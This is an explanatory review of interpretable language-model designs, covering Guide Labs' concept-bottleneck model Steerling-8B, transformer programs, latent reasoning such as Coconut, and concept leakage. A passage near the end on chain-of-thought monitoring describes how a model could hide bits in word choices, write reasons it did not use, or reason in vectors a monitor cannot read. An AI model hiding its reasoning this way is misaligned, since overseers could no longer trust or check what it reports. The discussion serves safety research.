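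Nobody has shown that any of these designs makes a capable model easier to understand. Kerce and Fox's models are about 100,000 times smaller than Kimi K3, and their training text is simpler than web text. One pair of researchers designed both architectures, one researcher designed Ledger Residuals, and in each case they also defined most of the measures of success. Tests that other groups already use, such as circuit size at equal loss, would make a fairer comparison.

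Ordinary training may also separate some kinds of information without a built-in boundary. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small ordinary transformers, trained on artificial sequences with several interacting sources, gave each source its own subspace of the stream. The researchers could predict how many dimensions the model would use. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) found numbers and variable names in separate subspaces of a 512-dimensional stream. Swapping the 10 components for numbers, or the 26 for names, between two programs changed the model's answer accordingly. If ordinary training already does this, a designer's boundary may cut across the divisions the model would have made. However, analysts know where a designer's boundary is, whereas the researchers in these two studies had to know which kinds of information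 to look for before they could find the subspaces.

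## Training experiments with named concepts and other symbolic bottlenecks

The models by Kerce and Fox and by Vemula fix where components may write, and the Parity Transformer fixes the direction of every dictionary entry, but an analyst still has to work out afterwards what the contents mean. In a symbolic bottleneck, designers constrain the contents in advance. They either give each entry a meaning, such as "legal text", and train the model to keep to it, or limit each entry to a short list of discrete values, so that a person could write out every state it can take.

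The idea of naming a network's entries comes from image recognition. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network scores a list of named properties and then predicts the answer from those scores. A model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays might first score bone spurs, and a doctor who disagrees with that score can change it and see the new grade. This approach is harder to apply to language, because no short list of properties is enough to predict the next word.

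### A concept module before the output head

The company Guide Labs has trained a language model with named concepts and 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can write up to 64 of them in parallel. Its concept module sits after the last transformer layer. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe how the module turns the final stream vector *h* into two lists of scores between 0 and 1:

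$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h))$$

Here *f* and *g* are small learned networks and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. The list *k* has a score for each of about 33,000 named concepts, and *u* has one for each of about 100,000 concepts that the model invents for itself. Every concept also has a learned direction in the stream, and the module adds up the directions in proportion to the scores:

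$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The unembedding is then applied to the sum, so each concept adds to a word's score the product of the concept's own score and the inner product of its direction with that word's unembedding row. If "legal text" has a score of 0.8 and its inner product with the row for "plaintiff" is 2.5, the concept adds 2.0 to that word's score. Setting the concept to zero lowers the word's score by exactly 2.0.

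### Labels for a trillion tokens

Training with named concepts requires labelled text on the scale of pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs produced it. The company used software to extract hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merge them into the 33,000 concepts. It then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens, in chunks averaging about 112 tokens. If a chunk has no label for a concept, the concept is treated as unknown, not absent.

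The labels don't show which tokens in a chunk express the concept, so the concept loss combines the scores over the whole chunk:

$$P_c = 1 - \prod_{t \in \text{chunk}} (1 - p_{c,t})$$

Here *p* is concept *c*'s score at token *t*. *P* would be the chance that the concept occurs at least once if the tokens were independent and each score were a probability. Training pushes *P* towards the chunk's label. *P* is 0.68 if one token scores 0.68 and the other 111 score zero, but also if all 112 tokens score 0.01. The loss can therefore be the same whether the score picks out the relevant word or stays just above zero throughout.

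The full objective has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The token loss is the usual prediction error. The independence loss penalises covariance between the named part *k̂* and the unnamed part *û*, to discourage the model from storing the same information in both. The reconstruction loss trains *û* to match what remains of *h* after subtracting the concepts labelled as present.

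The unnamed part is closer to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because its entries get their labels after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) multiplies a concept's direction by the unembedding and lists the words it promotes most. This is the logit lens, applied in the one place where the architecture justifies it. The resulting labels describe a concept's effect on the next word and may be a poor guide to when it becomes active. The discovered concepts include British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. Most named concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45 for coherence and most discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30, but a language model rated both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness.

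To save parameters, Madsen and colleagues store the discovered directions as a product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension of 256. All 100,000 directions therefore lie in the same 256-dimensional subspace of a stream about 4,000 wide, nearly 400 per dimension. So the discovered concepts are in superposition by design, even though each has its own score.

### The channel that carries the rest

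In the 2025 description, the unembedding reads only *k̂ + û*. The released model adds a third term, which Guide Labs calls the residual, though it is not the residual stream:

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

By this definition, *k̂ + û + ε* equals *h*, so unless somebody edits a score, the unembedding receives the same vector it would receive without the module. The module sorts the content of the final vector but doesn't limit what the vector can contain. Only the training losses push content out of the leftover term and into the concepts. In that sense, Steerling-8B has less of a bottleneck than the Parity Transformer, whose feed-forward blocks can't read what its dictionary discards.

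According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the concept module contributes over 84% of the model's token predictions. Madsen and colleagues report that this share rose from 62% to 85% during pretraining and was 87.6% in the finished model. These figures include both named and discovered concepts, so the share from concepts with labels fixed in advance must be smaller.

Guide Labs also reports that removing the leftover term at test time had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1 billion parameters without the term, its abilities suffered enough that they kept the term. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, and a model may need the leftover term much more to predict ordinary text.

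The constraint also applies only at the output end of the network, where the final vector was already the easiest to read. The layers below can write in any direction, and their streams have the same problems of superposition and curved features as any other model's. If the module shows that "legal text" contributed to the word "plaintiff", that is an exact account of the last step. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers identified the text as legal, or whether they had selected the word for some other reason.

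### How fixed is the tax?

Ismail and colleagues describe the drop in performance from adding the concept module as a "fixed tax". They trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models in three sizes, each with and without the module. Average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same with and without it, and the gap was smaller in the larger models. They also fitted a power law to the loss and the benchmark error as functions of training compute. On a logarithmic plot, the lines with and without the module were almost parallel.

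Parallel lines mean that the loss is higher by a constant ratio, and even a small ratio can take a lot more compute to make up. If the loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a model of any size whose loss is 2% too high needs about 50% more compute to catch up.

The 2026 study covers a thousandfold range of compute. Madsen and colleagues report that the module shifts the exponents of the best scaling plan by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and conclude that the penalty for using it does not grow. That doesn't quite follow, because an exponent that differs by 0.02 changes the result by about 5% over a tenfold increase in compute and by 15% over a thousandfold increase. The module's share of the parameters does shrink as models get larger. It is 4% at 8 billion parameters, and by their estimate it would fall below 1% in a frontier model.

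They also claim that models become easier to interpret as they grow, and they used small models to forecast four measures for Steerling-8B. The share of the model's prediction that goes through concepts was 0.876, against a forecast of 0.844. The rating of how well concepts match their labels was 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, against a forecast of 3.97. The error in detecting concepts also matched the forecast.

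The fourth measure, the independence loss, was 1.55. Madsen and colleagues describe the model as better than expected because their formula based on total compute predicted 2.16. Their other formula, which uses the model's actual size and number of training tokens, predicted 0.62. By that standard, the separation between named and unnamed concepts is much worse than expected.

All these figures, including the comparisons with other models, come from the company. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the benchmark average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This doesn't show how much performance is lost by using concepts, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Some of Steerling's weaknesses have nothing to do with concepts. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice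 test on which guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues blame a schedule that masked too much of the text. A trial with more even masking and better data raised the score to 41.6% within 10 billion tokens, although the model still solved only 5.5% of a set of short programming problems.

### Steering and an outside test

If the model uses its concepts, changing one should change what it writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this near the end of pretraining by adding a concept's direction inside the network, before the module. A language model rated the results for 72 concepts from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than a prompt that asked for it (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They attribute this to the lack of such changes in training,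 and they added a training phase with injected concepts to the 150-billion-token run that followed. Their method also assumes that a concept's direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the output, which logit lens results give reason to doubt.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested the released model in *Interpretability without actionability*, using descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. For each case, they tried various levels for the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard. The best setting, which switched those concepts off, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made the model miss 29 it had caught, which was not significantly different.

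This is only weak evidence against the claim that the concepts give precise control, because the model could barely do the task. It flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. A model that flagged 36% of the dangerous cases at random would, if asked again, correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 catches, which is close to the result for random concepts. Steerling-8B is a base model that Guide Labs had not trained to follow instructions, so it may have had little medical judgement for a concept to bring out. Basu and colleagues used a probe to show that another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, held information about the hazards that it didn't use in its answers, but they didn't probe Steerling.

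The paper attributes the failure to the sparsity of the concepts, since 99.92% of the scores were below 0.01. Sparsity alone isn't a fault, because a readable bottleneck should have few active entries, and this leaves about 27 of the 33,732 named concepts above the threshold at a time. The paper also describes the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so the 20 concepts for a given hazard may have had little to do with triage.

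### Named neurons and discrete programs

Before Steerling, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) described a layer in which each neuron learns one named concept. Earlier text classifiers of this type used GPT-4 to score the concepts for every text. The newer design avoids that step and handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts. It also generates text, with unnamed neurons next to the named ones for information the named concepts don't cover. The unnamed neurons are trained so that a classifier can't recover the named concepts from them. Otherwise, the model could use them to write a negative review even with the "negative review" neuron switched off.

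In Friedman and colleagues' 2023 models, each block of the stream holds one value from a short list of unnamed values. For each value of its query block, a head learns which value to look for in its key block. It then finds a position with that value and copies the content of that position's value block. A rule might be "if the current token is *b*, look for an *a*". During training, the model chooses blocks and rules probabilistically, and the probabilities sharpen until each choice is nearly certain. Software then converts the trained model into a Python program, with one function per head and a lookup table for each feed-forward block. A table that reads two blocks of 32 possible values has 1,024 rows.

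The program is the model itself, so it describes the computation exactly. The models sorted short lists and labelled names in sentences about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. The method has not been extended to general text, and the program for a large model might be no easier to understand than its weights. A model with 144 heads and 32 values per block would need about 4,600 rules for the heads alone. A 2025 follow-up, *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, redesigned the attention rules and training procedure, and narrowed the performance gap with ordinary transformers on the same kinds of tasks.

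### The token as a bottleneck

The token an ordinary language model emits is already a symbolic bottleneck. The next position starts from that token's embedding, although the final vector could hold thousands of times more information than the token.

Attention also carries information from earlier positions to later ones. But a head in layer 20 reads what the earlier positions held when they entered layer 20 and can pass it only to later layers, so only a sampled token can carry a result back to layer 1. In a model with 50 layers, a calculation that takes 200 layers of work in strict sequence must therefore pass through a sampled token at least three times. On hard problems, some of the work has to appear in the text, which is why researchers hope to monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

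The words may not mean what they seem to mean. A model's free choice between "so" and "therefore" can carry one bit that a reader wouldn't notice, and a thousand such choices could carry a thousand bits. A model may also work out an answer in its vectors and then write reasons it didn't use. Still, the text limits how much information can pass from one step to the next, and someone can paraphrase it to see whether the answer changes.

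Some designs remove this limit. In late 2024, researchers at Meta described Coconut, which skips sampling for part of the reasoning and feeds the final stream vector into the next position as its starting value. They trained it by replacing the written steps with such vectors in stages. With GPT-2, it beat written reasoning on a logic puzzle that requires planning (97% against 77.5%) but did worse on school maths problems (34% against 43%). It also needed far fewer steps. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats the same few layers many times before it emits each token. That model still writes text, but it can do much more computation between tokens.

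A model that passes vectors from step to step could compute for hundreds of layers without producing anything a person can read. Researchers would also lose the paraphrase check, because nobody can paraphrase a vector without knowing what it means. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warns that models which reason this way may not need to put their thoughts into words at all, and asks developers to weigh that loss when they choose an architecture. A monitor would have to interpret the vectors with tools such as natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

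### What a concept score can hide

The main objection to named bottlenecks is leakage, where a score carries information beyond what its label describes. Suppose a model learns to score "legal text" at 0.90 for French contracts and 0.91 for English ones. The label is right both times, but a later layer can recover the language from the second decimal. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* showed in 2021 that concept models leak information this way and that the natural remedies don't fully prevent it. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites more recent work on measuring leakage with information theory and on how side channels increase accuracy but reduce interpretability.

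Steerling's output step is linear, so a single score can only make its own concept's direction longer or shorter, but many scores together can produce other directions. If all 33,732 named concepts had a score of 0.005 and their directions were random and of length 1, the sum would have a length of about 0.92, nearly as much as one fully active concept. Unless the software discards such small scores, the model could use them to write content that no label describes, and someone inspecting the top concepts would see nothing unusual. Models with softmax linear units had the same weakness, because they stored features in small activations.

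*Steerling-8B*, a discussion post on an AI safety forum, raises a related concern. Guide Labs trains the model's concept scores to match labels, so the scores may match without causally affecting the model's decisions. This is wrong about the last step, because the unembedding adds the concepts' directions, so changing a score changes the words' probabilities. It could be right about the earlier layers, which may compute an answer first and then produce the scores that the concept loss rewards.

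Guide Labs' own measurements show that the named and unnamed parts of the model came to hold some overlapping information. The independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the last third and reached about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues link the rise partly to using less teacher forcing as training went on. Early in training, they often gave the output step the true labels in place of the model's own scores.

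Teacher forcing reduces leakage because a true label is either 0 or 1, with no further decimals that could carry extra information. Madsen and colleagues found that replacing the scores with true labels less than half the time made the concepts match their labels less well without making the model more capable, which suggests that the scores stop representing their named concepts when nothing in training ties them to those concepts. The independence loss is a weaker remedy because it detects only linear relations. If one quantity takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their covariance is zero, although the first completely determines the second. The adversarial training in the 2024 design can detect more, but only what its classifier can find.

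The strictest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the output step uses it. With 27 active concepts out of 33,732, the choice of concepts could then carry at most about 313 bits. A model could still switch on "maritime law" as a code for French, and a hard bottleneck usually lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed combining hard concepts with a side channel for the missing information. This recovers the accuracy, but it is again unclear what the side channel holds.

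Guide Labs tested Steerling without its leftover term, but that term is only one of the places where the model could carry information that the names don't describe. A fuller test would also round the named scores, remove the discovered concepts, and measure the loss on ordinary text after each change. The increase in loss would show how much the prediction depends on decimals and unnamed directions that the labels don't explain. If the increase were small, the names would account for most of what the output step uses.
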